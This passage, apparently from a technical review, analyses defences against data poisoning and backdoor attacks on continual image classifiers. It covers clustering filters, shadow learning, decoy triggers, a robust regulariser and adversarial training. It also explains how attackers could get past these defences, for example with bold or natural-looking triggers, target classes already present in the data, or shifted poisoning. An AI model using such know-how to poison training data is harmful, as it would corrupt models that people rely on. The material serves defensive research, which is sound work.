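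For a linear classifier the two comparisons are identical. Let $h$ be the features that enter the classifier, $W_y$ the row of weights for class $y$, and $p_y$ the probability the classifier gives to that class. The loss is $-\log p_y$. Its derivative with respect to the class's score is $p_y-1$, and the score is $W_y\cdot h$ plus a constant, so

$$\nabla_{W_y}L=(p_y-1)\,h$$

The gradient is the feature vector multiplied by a negative number. The reference gradient has the same form, with its own probability and features. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the two minus signs cancel, which leaves

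$$1-\cos\big((p_y-1)h,\;(p_y^{\text{ref}}-1)h^{\text{ref}}\big)=1-\cos(h,h^{\text{ref}})$$

For example, let $h=(3,4)$ with probability 0.9 and $h^{\text{ref}}=(4,3)$ with probability 0.6. The gradients are $(-0.3,-0.4)$ and $(-1.6,-1.2)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, the same as that of the features, so the discrepancy is 0.04 either way.

Lin and colleagues nearly concede this. In a passage on numerical scope, they mention an idealised cancellation and say that departures from it, such as those caused by rounding when a probability is almost 1, are not evidence of a separate gradient mechanism. They also call for a test comparing the gradient cosine with the cosine of the same classifier inputs. But elsewhere they present a plot in which gradient distance separates suspects better than feature distance. The two distances probably come from different features, since clustering uses only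 the frozen network's output and the classifier also receives the expert's own features. A designer can get the same test by comparing the classifier inputs directly, without computing gradients.

The paper's guarantee for this step fails for the same reason. One of its lemmas states that a gradient far from the class's typical gradient must have a large discrepancy. A gradient that points in the same direction as the typical one but is twice as long is a counterexample. Its discrepancy is zero, but the lemma requires at least 0.5. This happens when two images have the same features but the probabilities in the formula are 0.2 and 0.6.

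### Results under three attacks

Lin and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks, CIFAR-100 into ten and Tiny ImageNet into twenty, all in the class-incremental setting. They poisoned 5% of the data in every task. BadNets, the simplest attack, adds a small white square to the image and changes the label. The Latent Task Backdoor (LTB) targets the parts of the model that later training changes least. CBACL blends a faint pattern into the whole image and tries to pull the poisoned images' features together. The table gives the learner's clean accuracy in per cent, followed by the attack success rate where there was an attack.

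| Dataset | No attack | BadNets | LTB | CBACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.30 | 99.10 / 0.37 | 99.02 / 0.31 | 99.17 / 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.20 | 90.94 / 0.07 | 92.15 / 0.12 | 91.50 / 0.45 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93.45 | 91.19 / 0.15 | 92.05 / 1.20 | 91.80 / 0.50 |

None of the eleven comparison methods came near these accuracies on CIFAR-100. Two of them, AIR and one based on logit calibration, address perturbed test inputs and were not designed to stop backdoors.

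The low attack success rates are weaker evidence for the defence than they seem, because BadNets barely worked on some undefended learners. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded on only 0.84% of triggered images against ER-ACE and 2.45% against GEM, two ordinary replay learners. LTB succeeded more often against both, at 11% and 15%.

The learner loses one to two points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attack. The filter's effect on accuracy on clean data is unknown, because Lin and colleagues did not run the same learner on that data with the filter switched off.

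### Why relabelling seems worth 29 points, or nothing

The measured effect of relabelling differs greatly between two ablation studies, which remove or add components to see what each contributes. Both use CIFAR-100 under the BadNets attack. The first averages three runs with different random seeds, and the second adds one component at a time.

| Study | Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
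|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | DER++, a replay learner with no defence | 42.9 | 35.8 |
| Removal | Filter and relabelling, no separate experts | 35.0 | 0.10 |
| Removal | Experts, no defence | 89.9 | 27.5 |
| Removal | Experts and filter, no relabelling | 91.4 | 0.14 |
| Removal | Full method | 91.2 | 0.08 |
| Addition | Filter only | 55.7 | 3.22 |
| Addition | Filter and warm-up | 61.8 | 1.19 |
| Addition | Filter, warm-up and relabelling | 90.7 | 1.47 |
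| Addition | Full method | 90.2 | 0.07 |

In the second study, relabelling raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to recovering harmless images that the filter had discarded. Yet the learner in the first study discarded suspect samples, never recovered them, and still reached 91.4%, so a shortage of training images cannot be the main explanation for the 61.8%.

The likely cause is how the learner chooses an expert. In the second study, only the version in the last row uses prototypes for this. The versions above it let the most confident expert answer, and an expert trained on just ten classes can be very confident about an image from outside them. The first study apparently kept the prototypes when it removed relabelling, so the right expert usually still received the image. Relabelling may help in the second study by making the experts' confidence more comparable,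 perhaps because some suspect samples receive labels from earlier tasks. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

Prototypes also explain the last drop in attack success, from 1.47% to 0.07%. When the most confident expert is used for the prediction, a single expert with a backdoor can be selected for any image that carries the trigger. The trigger, a small white square, hardly changes the features from the frozen network, so with prototypes an image of a wolf with the trigger is still sent to the expert trained on wolves. However, the relabelling step still uses the most confident expert, which could have acquired a backdoor in an earlier task.

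A designer who uses prototypes can probably leave out relabelling. In the removal study, relabelling changed accuracy by 0.2 points and attack success by 0.06, both well within the variation between runs. Relabelling also adds risk. When Lin and colleagues loosened the limit on the discrepancy from 0.3 to 0.7 on CIFAR-10, attack success rose from about zero to 2.7% and accuracy fell slightly.

In the removal study, experts with no defence reached 89.9% accuracy, so almost all of the advantage over DER++ comes from dynamic expansion on a good pretrained network.

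### How much the label check does alone

An attacker may use the same target class in every task, even though that class belongs to only one of them. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, Lin and colleagues set the target to class 0, which appears only in the first task. Every poisoned image in a later task therefore has a label that does not belong to that task, and the first step of the pipeline detects it before clustering.

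If the main experiments also used a single target class, the label check caught 80% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 90% on CIFAR-100 and 95% on Tiny ImageNet. Anyone could do the same by listing the labels in a batch and deleting images whose labels don't belong to the task, such as apples in a batch of wolves and tractors. The check leaves later experts with no examples of the target class from which to learn the backdoor. Neither ablation tests the label check alone, so the contribution of clustering is unknown.

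The task that contains the target class is the one that tests clustering. Attack success averaged 0.07% over ten tasks, so it was at most 0.7% on any one of them. The backdoor therefore failed on this task too. Either the clustering worked, despite the doubts about frozen features, or the trigger, a small white square, was too faint in those features for an expert to learn.

A sensible attacker would choose a target class that is already in the delivered data, so a label check would not flag the poisoned samples. The check would also find nothing in Umer and Polikar's domain-incremental attacks, because all tasks there share the same labels.

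A clean pretrained network can catch false labels more directly. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to flag images whose labels it assigns a low probability. A wolf labelled as a tractor would stand out even if no other image had the same trigger. This check alone cannot detect poisoned images with correct labels, so the method also looks for images that the suspect model classifies with unusually high confidence. A comparison with the CLIP label check alone would show whether clustering adds anything when the poisoned images have false labels.

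### A strong backbone and weak baselines

Lin and colleagues used a public vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) reports that 9 of the 10 CIFAR-10 classes and 61 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes overlap with ImageNet's, and Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. The network had therefore already been trained on many of the "new" classes. Prototypes will probably be less accurate, and clusters less reliable, for images unlike anything in ImageNet, such as medical scans.

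Choosing the nearest prototype can classify images by itself. *Steering Prototypes with Prompt-tuning for Rehearsal-free Continual Learning* (2023) uses this method as a training-free baseline, averaging each class's features from a frozen transformer and assigning each new image to the class with the closest average. Lin and colleagues compute nearly the same averages, then use an expert. They do not report how accurate the prototypes would be alone, so it is unclear how much the experts add.

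The comparison methods used the same network but trained for one epoch, while the proposed method trained for six. On a CIFAR-100 task with batches of 32 images, one epoch is about 157 training steps, and six epochs are more than 900 if the filter discards little. Better training would probably have helped the comparison methods. In *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), DER++ averaged 66.9% over five experiments with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, even though 389 classes similar to those in the tests had been removed from the pretraining data. The mix of datasets differs, so this figure is only a rough guide to what DER++ could have scored instead of 42.9%.

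The main results come from a single run per method, and some look unstable. Fine-tuning, one of the backdoor defences in the comparison, scored 39.2% on clean CIFAR-100 but 74.4% under BadNets, and poisoning does not normally raise accuracy this much. The proposed method's results also vary. It reached 99.1% on CIFAR-10 under BadNets in the main comparison, but only about 92% to 94% in a study of its settings that used the same dataset, attack and poisoning rate. The three-run averages on CIFAR-100 are more trustworthy.

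### Other shares of poison

Every comparison between methods uses 5% poison. At 1%, which was enough for the attacks of Umer and Polikar, the tractor class in the earlier example would have 545 images, of which 50 carry the trigger. Giving such a small group its own centre barely reduces the k-means error if the real tractors differ more among themselves. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a filter for fine-tuning language models, notes that filters that compare samples with each other generally depend on having enough data and do worse when poisoned samples are far outnumbered. Its filter therefore scores each sample from its own gradient before setting a threshold.

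The experiment also differs from some of the attacks it is meant to represent, because it poisons every task equally. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024), which introduced LTB, the attacker influences the training of only one task. The filter then has to catch the one poisoned task while leaving the many clean ones intact.

### What the clustering theorem assumes

Lin and colleagues also offer a proof that clustering separates the poisoned images of a class from the clean ones. The proof assumes that the distance between the two groups' average features is larger than the sum of the groups' spreads, and that there are enough images to estimate the averages well.

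This does not follow, even if k-means finds both averages exactly. Suppose the features vary in only one direction, each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 2.1 apart. With 475 clean and 250 poisoned images, both of the theorem's conditions hold. The boundary between the clusters lies 1.05 from each average, so about 15% of each group falls on the wrong side. (Dividing all the distances by a constant makes them fit features of length 1.) The proof shows that the estimated averages stay apart, but this guarantees little about how individual images are clustered.

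The theorem also does not establish that the poisoned group is the more compact one, although the rule depends on it. An attacker can also try to break the assumption itself. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that make poisoned and clean samples hard to tell apart in a network's features, and found that defences relying on a separation then perform poorly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the filter.

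### An earlier filter for federated training

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many clients, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, a server sends out the model, some of the clients train it on their own data, and the server combines their changes. The server never receives individual images, so it has to filter clients instead.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, found that filters which work well in one round fail over many rounds. A little poisoned data gets past the filter each time, and the model keeps learning from it until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. They call this backdoor leakage. With only 3% of clients malicious, it eventually defeated every existing defence they tried.

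Shadow learning defends against backdoors by training two models. The first learns from all clients and will acquire the backdoor. The second, the shadow model, learns only from clients that pass a filter, and stops training as soon as its accuracy on the attacker's target class levels off. At test time, the first model classifies the image. If it predicts the target class, the shadow model's answer is used instead. A trigger can only push images towards the target class, so the first model's other answers are safe to use.

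Each client averages the features of its target-class images and sends the average to the server. The server estimates the mean and spread of the honest averages with a method that tolerates some bad values. It then rescales the features so that honest clients vary equally in every direction, and removes the clients that stand out most. Rescaling can expose poison that plain k-means misses. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poison shifts a tenth of the samples by 5 in the second direction. K-means splits the data along the first direction and misses the poison. After rescaling, the poisoned samples lie five standard deviations from the rest.

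The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, for this filter alone and for shadow learning. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Malicious clients | EMNIST, filter alone | EMNIST, shadow learning | CIFAR-10, filter alone | CIFAR-10, shadow learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99.0 | 0.7 | 75.8 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 99.3 | 1.0 | 88.3 | 3.6 |
| 45% | 100 | 5.0 | 90.9 | 18.7 |

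Accuracy on clean EMNIST images stayed above 99.5%. These tests covered a wider range of poisoning than Lin and colleagues did, but they assumed that the server knew the target class and that all clients had similar data. Knowing the exact target class matters less, because attack success stayed near zero when the server had only narrowed the target down to nine of the ten classes. Differences between clients' data can matter more. When clients had dissimilar data and 15% were malicious, attack success was 3% if each client averaged only its images from the target class, and 57% if it averaged all its images.

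The filter also discards honest clients by design. The server sets a threshold that removes 1.5 times the maximum expected number of malicious clients. If that maximum is 15 in 100, the server removes about 22 clients. At least seven of these are honest even when the filter catches every malicious client, and all 22 are honest when there is no attack.

Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the filter. Like the guarantee for clustering, it assumes separable poison, but its conditions are more explicit: the features are bell-shaped, the gap between clean and poisoned data is large enough, and the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction. Under these conditions, the filter can cut a poisoned share of $\alpha$ to the order of $\alpha^3$ with 90% probability. This requires at least on the order of $d^2/\alpha^3$ clients, where $d$ is the number of features. For ten features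 and 15% malicious clients, that is about 30,000 clients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Shadow learning does not transfer directly to a continual learner. Wang and colleagues want a model that performs well on current data and do not require it to retain what it learned from earlier data. They train a new shadow from scratch whenever the data for the target class changes. This requires clients who still hold images of that class, but in a class-incremental stream each class's images arrive only once. Lin and colleagues avoid leakage differently, by freezing each expert after its task, but any poison the filter misses during that task stays in the expert permanently.

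Stopping training early could limit the harm from poisoned samples that the filter misses. On EMNIST with 3% malicious clients, the attack succeeded on at most 1% of triggered images when the model reached 99% accuracy. With 25% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor before it learned the digits. A filter therefore doesn't have to find every poisoned sample if it removes enough for training to finish before the model learns the trigger.

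## Training on suspect data without detecting the poison

Detectors and filters protect a learner only from the poison they detect. An owner can also train on all the incoming data and try to limit the poison's effect during training. One way is to teach the model a conspicuous pattern that overrides the attacker's trigger. Another is to make the learner respond less to new data, especially where an attacker could do the most damage.

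### A visible decoy against a faint trigger

An attacker has to make a backdoor trigger faint to keep people from noticing it. Umer (2023) exploits this constraint in his Rowan University doctoral dissertation, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*. The model's owner doesn't need to hide anything, so they can train the model on a clearly visible pattern, which Umer expects to overpower the attacker's fainter one.

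In *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), a journal article with the same title, Umer and his adviser Robi Polikar describe the visible pattern as a random decoy. They tested it on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with learners that replay either stored or generated images, and they report that it made these learners considerably more robust. The method aims to classify images correctly even when they carry the attacker's trigger, without looking for poisoned images or removing them.

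The owner does not have to know the attacker's target task or class, or the trigger's shape, size or location. This is an advantage over shadow learning, which needs at least a rough idea of the target class, and over clustering, which works only if the poisoned images form a tight group. But the decoy still depends on the attacker's trigger being the weaker of the two patterns.

Researchers have tried similar ideas in one-off training. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023), the defender plants a second backdoor, whose trigger is a harmless pattern called a stamp. The attacker's trigger may still fool the model when it appears alone, but adding the stamp to the same image should suppress the trigger's effect. An owner can't tell which test images carry the attacker's trigger, so the obvious approach is to stamp them all. To plant the second backdoor, the defender has to find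 a small set of poisoned training images, which is much easier than finding them all. In the experiments of *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (2024), a defensive backdoor also performed well against a wide range of attacks.

A continual learner could also forget the decoy as it learns later tasks. Replay may help if the replayed images include some with the decoy. Regularisation-based learners such as EWC and LwF have no old images to replay, so results from replay learners do not show that a decoy would last in them.

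### If the attacker's trigger is visible too

A trigger can work even when it is plainly visible, as the checkerboard used by Zhong and colleagues was. Faintness just makes the poisoned images harder to find by eye. An attacker who knows about the decoy could choose an equally bold trigger, and there would be no particular reason to expect the decoy to override it.

This would make the attacker easier to catch. Umer and Polikar note in their study of faint triggers that an owner who audits the data can easily detect a visible one. The ease of detection depends on the number of poisoned images. If 50 of a task's 5,000 images carry a visible trigger, an owner who looks at 300 random images has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only five images carry it, the chance is 27%, and the owner would have to look at about 2,250 images to reach 95%.

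A visible trigger may also look harmless. If the attacker's poisoned photographs all show a wolf behind a wire fence, an inspector could see the fence in every one and suspect nothing. A designer who uses a decoy should therefore test it against bold and natural-looking triggers as well as faint ones. The designer should also train the same learner on clean data with and without the decoy to measure how much the decoy reduces performance.

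### Noise that averages zero

Hu and Duan's robust regulariser is meant for an attacker who may poison every task, but only with limited noise that averages zero. Rejecting suspicious tasks would not help against this attacker, because the model's owner would have to discard nearly all of them.

Suppose a learner predicts a building's heating energy use from two inputs, the outdoor temperature and the number of people inside, with one weight for each. Every month a supplier delivers new readings, which form one task. The attacker can alter the energy readings but not the inputs.

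To attack the occupancy weight, the attacker tosses a coin each month. On heads, they raise the energy readings from crowded days and lower those from quiet days. On tails, they do the opposite. The changes average zero over many months, so the attack is non-shifted. Within a month, though, all the changes push the occupancy weight in the same direction, so they do much more harm than ordinary measurement errors, which partly cancel out.

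The attack works best on a weight that the data give little information about. The data strength $g_j$ is the sum of the squared deviations of input $j$ from its mean in one task. If occupancy hardly varies, its data strength is low, and small changes to the energy readings are enough to make its estimated weight very different.

### The defender's problem

The defender has to decide how far each weight should move. Let $s_j$ be the share of the distance that weight $j$ moves from its old value towards the value that the new data point to. A stiffer penalty makes $s_j$ smaller. Let $R_j$ be the weight's prior risk, meaning its expected squared error before the task, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the honest noise in each reading. The attacker spends $m_j$ of the budget $M$ on weight $j$. The two sides then play

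$$\min_{s_1,\dots,s_p}\;\max_{m_1+\cdots+m_p\le M}\;\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left[(1-s_j)^2R_j+\frac{s_j^2\,(\sigma^2+m_j)}{g_j}\right]$$

with no $s_j$ or $m_j$ below zero. The first term in the brackets is the old error that remains after the update. The second is the noise that the update brings in. A large step removes more old error but admits more noise, whether honest or malicious.

Hu and Duan first write the problem with full matrices, because in general an attacker can target any combination of weights. The version above applies when every task has the same independent directions in weight space, although the strength of the data along each direction may differ between tasks. This means that the matrices $X_t^\top X_t$ commute, where $X_t$ contains the inputs of task $t$. In the heating example, the directions are the two weights if occupancy and temperature are uncorrelated in every task.

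Each unit of the attacker's budget used on direction $j$ adds $s_j^2/g_j$ to the risk, so the attacker's best reply is to put the whole budget into the direction where this quantity, the exposure, is highest. The defender therefore has an incentive to lower the highest exposure, even if that slows learning.

### One update with two directions

Suppose the data strength is 1 for occupancy and 4 for temperature. The prior risk is 1 for each weight, the noise variance is 1, and the attacker's budget is 10.

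The standard rule, which Zhao and colleagues derived for clean tasks and Hu and Duan treat as equivalent to EWC, minimises the risk without an attack. Its step is

$$s_j=\frac{R_jg_j}{R_jg_j+\sigma^2}$$

which gives 1/2 for occupancy and 4/5 for temperature. The robust rule gives 3/17 and 6/17. The table shows the effects on each weight.

| | Standard, occupancy | Standard, temperature | Robust, occupancy | Robust, temperature |
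|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the way moved | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Old error that remains | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Honest noise admitted | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Risk without an attack | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Risk added per unit of the attacker's budget | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Without an attack, the total risk is 0.70 under the standard rule and 1.16 under the robust rule. Against the standard rule, the attacker uses the whole budget on occupancy, which adds 10 × 0.25 and raises the total to 3.20. Against the robust rule, the attacker can add only 10 × 0.031, for a total of 1.47.

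If the learner had ignored the task, the total risk would have stayed at 2. Training on the poisoned task with the standard rule is therefore worse than not training on it, whereas with the robust rule the learner still learns something useful from it.

On clean data, however, the robust rule removes only 0.84 of the original risk of 2, compared with 1.30 for the standard rule. This is because it doesn't detect which tasks are poisoned, so it moves less towards all new data. If the attacker poisons each task with probability $q$, the expected risk after this update is $0.70+2.50q$ under the standard rule and $1.16+0.31q$ under the robust rule. The robust rule has the lower expected risk only if $q$ is above about 21%.

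### How the rule chooses the protected directions

Proposition 5.2 gives the solution for any number of directions. It starts by calculating

$$b_j=\frac{R_jg_j+\sigma^2}{R_j\sqrt{g_j}}$$

for each direction and sorting the directions from the lowest $b_j$ to the highest. The exposure under the standard rule is $1/b_j^2$, so the most exposed direction comes first. For the first $k$ directions in this order, the defender then calculates

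$$A_k=\frac{M+k\sigma^2+\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_jg_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j\sqrt{g_j}}$$

and finds the largest $k$ for which $A_k>b_k$. Hu and Duan call these $k$ directions the protected set. In each of them, the learner moves by $s_j=\sqrt{g_j}/A_k$. In the others, it uses the standard step.

The rule lowers the exposure of every protected direction to the same level, $1/A_k^2$, and leaves directions with lower exposure unchanged. The attacker no longer gains anything by choosing one protected direction over another.

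In the heating example, $b$ is 2 for occupancy and 2.5 for temperature. With both directions in the set,

$$A_2=\frac{10+2+1+4}{1+2}=\frac{17}{3}\approx5.67$$

This exceeds 2.5, so the rule protects both. Their steps are $1/5.67$ and $2/5.67$, which are the 3/17 and 6/17 used above.

With a budget of only 0.25, $A_1$ would be 2.25 and $A_2$ about 2.42. Because $A_2$ is below 2.5, the rule would protect only occupancy, reducing its step from 0.50 to 0.44 and leaving the temperature step at 0.80. The total risk would be 0.706 without an attack and 0.756 with one. The standard rule gives 0.700 and 0.763, so the difference is small and a weak attack hardly justifies changing the rule.

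The robust steps are also the best reply to an attack that puts 3.67 of the budget on occupancy and 6.33 on temperature. The defender behaves as if the noise variance were 4.67 for occupancy and 7.33 for temperature, instead of 1 for both. The steps and this attack form a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

The proposition also covers two special cases. If the new task carries no information about a direction, the weight stays where it is, whatever the penalty. If the defender believes a weight is exactly right, the penalty becomes infinite and the weight freezes. The defender's belief comes from a formula, not from measured errors, so it can be wrong. An undetected shifted attack could leave a weight far from its true value while the calculated risk remained low, and the rule would then slow the repairs that clean tasks could make.

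### What the defender has to know in advance

Using the rule requires values for the attacker's budget, the honest noise and the initial risk. The budget is the hardest to estimate because the attacker has every reason to hide it.

Underestimating or overestimating the budget hurts the learner. If the true budget in the heating example is 10 but the defender assumes 0.25, the total risk under attack is 2.68, which is worse than ignoring the task. If the defender assumes 100, the learner moves only 3% of the way in one direction and 6% in the other. The total risk is then about 1.84 with or without the attack, so the learner gains very little from a month of data.

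After each task, the defender also updates the risk estimates as if the worst attack had occurred. This gives an upper bound on the risk even if the defender doesn't know which tasks the attacker poisoned. But on a clean sequence, the estimates will be too pessimistic.

A simpler defence would be to multiply the standard penalty by the same factor in every direction. In the heating example, a factor of seven gives a total risk of 1.22 without an attack and 1.55 with one. The robust rule does better, at 1.16 and 1.47, but most of the improvement over 3.20 comes from slowing the learner down. Choosing a different penalty for each direction lowers the risk under attack by only another 0.08, though it could matter more in a model whose directions differ more widely.

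An owner who already uses EWC could test this by raising its $\lambda$. Hu and Duan's synthetic benchmark uses the penalty that is best for clean data, so it does not show how much of the robust rule's advantage a larger $\lambda$ would provide.

### What Theorem 5.3 proves

Theorem 5.3 describes the risk after many tasks when the protected set stays fixed, the data strengths stabilize, and each protected direction's share of the remaining risk approaches a constant $f_j$.

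The proof adds up the risks of the protected directions. If this sum is $\Phi_{t-1}$ before task $t$, then under the worst attack on that task it becomes

$$\Phi_t=\Phi_{t-1}-\frac{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j\sqrt{g_j}\right)^2}{M+k\sigma^2+\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_jg_j}$$

In the heating example, the sum falls by 9/17, from 2 to 1.47, as before. Once the risks are small, each decrease is roughly proportional to $\Phi^2$. Therefore $1/\Phi$ grows by about the same amount with every task, and $\Phi$ falls in proportion to $1/T$.

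For constant data strengths, and with $W$ as the upper limit on the initial risk, the resulting bound for the robust rule is

$$\frac{M+k\sigma^2}{T\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k}f_j\sqrt{g_j}\right)^2}+\sum_{j=k+1}^{p}\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/W+Tg_j}$$

The corresponding bound for the standard rule is

$$\max_j\frac{M}{Tg_j}+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/W+Tg_j}$$

Both bounds fall as $1/T$ if the budget $M$ is fixed. If $M$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the part due to the attack falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

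Hu and Duan say the robust bound improves on the standard one because a single direction with little data no longer determines the effect of the attack. If both directions in the heating example are protected and have equal shares of the remaining risk, the robust bound is about $5.3/T$, while the standard bound is about $11.3/T$.

### Why the advantage fades

The robust rule cannot keep this advantage against an attacker who always targets the weak direction. Under that attack, each month's data give an estimate of the occupancy weight with variance $\sigma^2+M=11$. No weighted average of $T$ such estimates can have a variance below $11/T$. The temperature weight adds at least $0.25/T$ in the long run, so the total is at least $11.25/T$, which the standard rule already achieves.

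The problem is that the shares $f_j$ depend on how the attacker spends the budget. For the two shares to stay equal, the attacker would have to spend only 1 of the 10 units on occupancy and 9 on temperature, where the data are strong. Under that milder attack, the standard rule's risk would be about $4.5/T$, lower than the robust rule's $5.3/T$. The theorem therefore compares the standard rule's worst case with a robust bound that may describe a weaker attack.

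The robust rule is still useful in the early tasks. The next table continues the heating example for ten months. The attacker spends the full budget on occupancy every month, and the defender assumes the equilibrium attack when updating the risk estimates. The last column gives the lowest total risk possible against this attack if the penalties are fixed without looking at the energy readings.

| Tasks | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Robust, clean | Robust, attacked | Lowest possible, attacked |
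|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 3.20 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

After ten attacked tasks, the robust rule's total risk is about a third lower than the standard rule's, but on clean data it is nearly twice as high. After 100 attacked tasks, the standard rule's risk is 0.110, and no rule of this type could get below 0.102, so an improvement of at most 8% is possible.

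The benefit is greatest for a learner that will receive only a few deliveries or that people will rely on from the start. An owner who expects hundreds of similar deliveries can use the standard rule and wait, because the rule's growing penalty will average out the noise almost as well as any other choice.

### An attacker who switches to a shift

An attacker who is free to choose would probably not use noise that averages zero. In the heating example, the same monthly budget of 10 lets the attacker shift the occupancy weight implied by the data by 3.16 in the same direction every month. The total risk then approaches 10 under either rule instead of falling to zero, as Theorem 3.1 predicts.

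The robust rule slows this attack. After ten months, the total risk is about 4.1, compared with 8.4 under the standard rule, because the robust learner has moved only 62% of the way towards the attacker's value, while the standard learner has moved 91%. An owner who checks the model against trusted readings would therefore have more time to notice the problem.

Small steps also reduce the harm from one bad delivery. After ten months, each month counts for 9.1% in the final occupancy weight under the standard rule. Under the robust rule, the first month counts for 8.1% and the last for 5.2%. The difference is modest, and the robust rule reduces the influence of good months as well as bad ones.

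The guarantee is most relevant when the attacker cannot use a shift, for instance because the owner compares long-run averages with a trusted sensor and corrects any difference. It may also be useful when nobody is attacking but the supplier's errors are large and affect many readings at once.

### From linear regression to CIFAR-100

Hu and Duan first tested the rule on synthetic linear regression, without assuming that all tasks share the same directions. The model had eight weights and learned from ten tasks of 20 samples each. As in the heating example, the noise variance and the initial risk were 1 and the attacker's budget was 10. The defender searched numerically for the best penalty matrix before each update. Over 500 simulated attacks, the robust rule's average error fell faster than the standard rule's.

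This agrees with the early advantage in the heating example, but it does not test the long-run rate in Theorem 5.3. Hu and Duan gave each task inputs with singular values from 0.1 to 10. Data strength is the square of the singular value, so it ranged from 0.01 to 100. In a direction with a strength of 0.01 in every task, ten tasks would provide a total strength of only 0.1, so the learner's weight would still depend mostly on its starting value. The long-run formula would become accurate there only after far more than 100 tasks.

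The choice of strengths also affects which direction is most exposed. When the noise variance and the prior risk are both 1, a direction of strength $g$ has exposure $g/(1+g)^2$ under the standard rule. This is highest at a strength of 1 and drops to about 0.01 at strengths of 0.01 and 100. A direction with almost no data is fairly safe at first because the learner hardly moves along it. As tasks accumulate, the strong directions become well established, and the greatest exposure shifts to directions with less and less data per task.

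The defender's problem is harder for neural networks. Hu and Duan add a term for differences between tasks to their approximation of the loss, so the penalty has to balance three sources of error: genuine differences between tasks, errors left in the old weights, and the attacker's noise. The approximation can be poor when the model moves far from the weights that suit each task, and this version has no convergence proof.

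They tested it on the same CIFAR-100 tasks and linear classifier used to test task-to-task verification. This time the attacker could poison every task, with a budget of 2,000, or 4 per image on average. The attack in the earlier test had a much larger budget, 38.4 million per poisoned task, but the new attack targeted the directions in which the classifier was most sensitive.

Accuracy rose faster with the robust rule than with EWC under this attack. iCaRL did worst, partly because it has no penalty on weight changes and probably also because its memory was small. It stored five images per class, or 500 in total, which is no more than a single task contains, so the newest task supplied at least half of the training images each time. Some of the stored images were probably poisoned too, since the attacker could poison every task.

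The experiment supports using the rule outside linear regression, but only for a linear classifier on top of a frozen network. It used classification loss, whereas the theorem assumes squared error. Hu and Duan compared the attacked learners with an attack-free run, but they do not describe running the robust rule on clean images. An owner would have to run that test before adopting the rule, because its smaller steps also slow learning from every honest task.

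## Resisting perturbed inputs at test time while learning new tasks

The defences so far protect against tampering with training data, but not against attacks on the finished model with adversarial examples, which are test images altered too faintly for people to notice. Ordinary training gives no protection either. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025) attacked a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network's accuracy fell from 91.8% to zero.

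The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the learner trains on images altered to raise its own loss. It solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ are the weights, $\ell$ is the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $\delta$ is a change of at most $\epsilon$ to each colour value. The inner problem finds the most harmful change, and the outer one finds weights that withstand it. In continual learning, $D$ consists of the current task and any replayed images.

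Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so learners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves every colour value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any value more than 8 levels from the original back to that limit. A step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so using ten makes training roughly ten times slower.

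### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a faint texture separates wolves from tractors in 95% of photographs, and their outlines separate them in 85%. If a small change can reverse the texture but not the outline, a robust model has to rely on the outline, and its accuracy on unaltered images drops from 95% to 85%.

The loss is larger for continual learners. The table gives Mi and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, in the class-incremental setting. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images altered by 20 steps of PGD.

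| Learner | Clean accuracy (%), ordinary training | Clean accuracy (%), adversarial training | Robust accuracy (%), ordinary training | Robust accuracy (%), adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | 91.8 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Replay, 5,120 stored images | 83.3 | 61.9 | 0.1 | 27.3 |
| Replay, 200 stored images | 48.8 | 28.2 | 0.3 | 17.9 |

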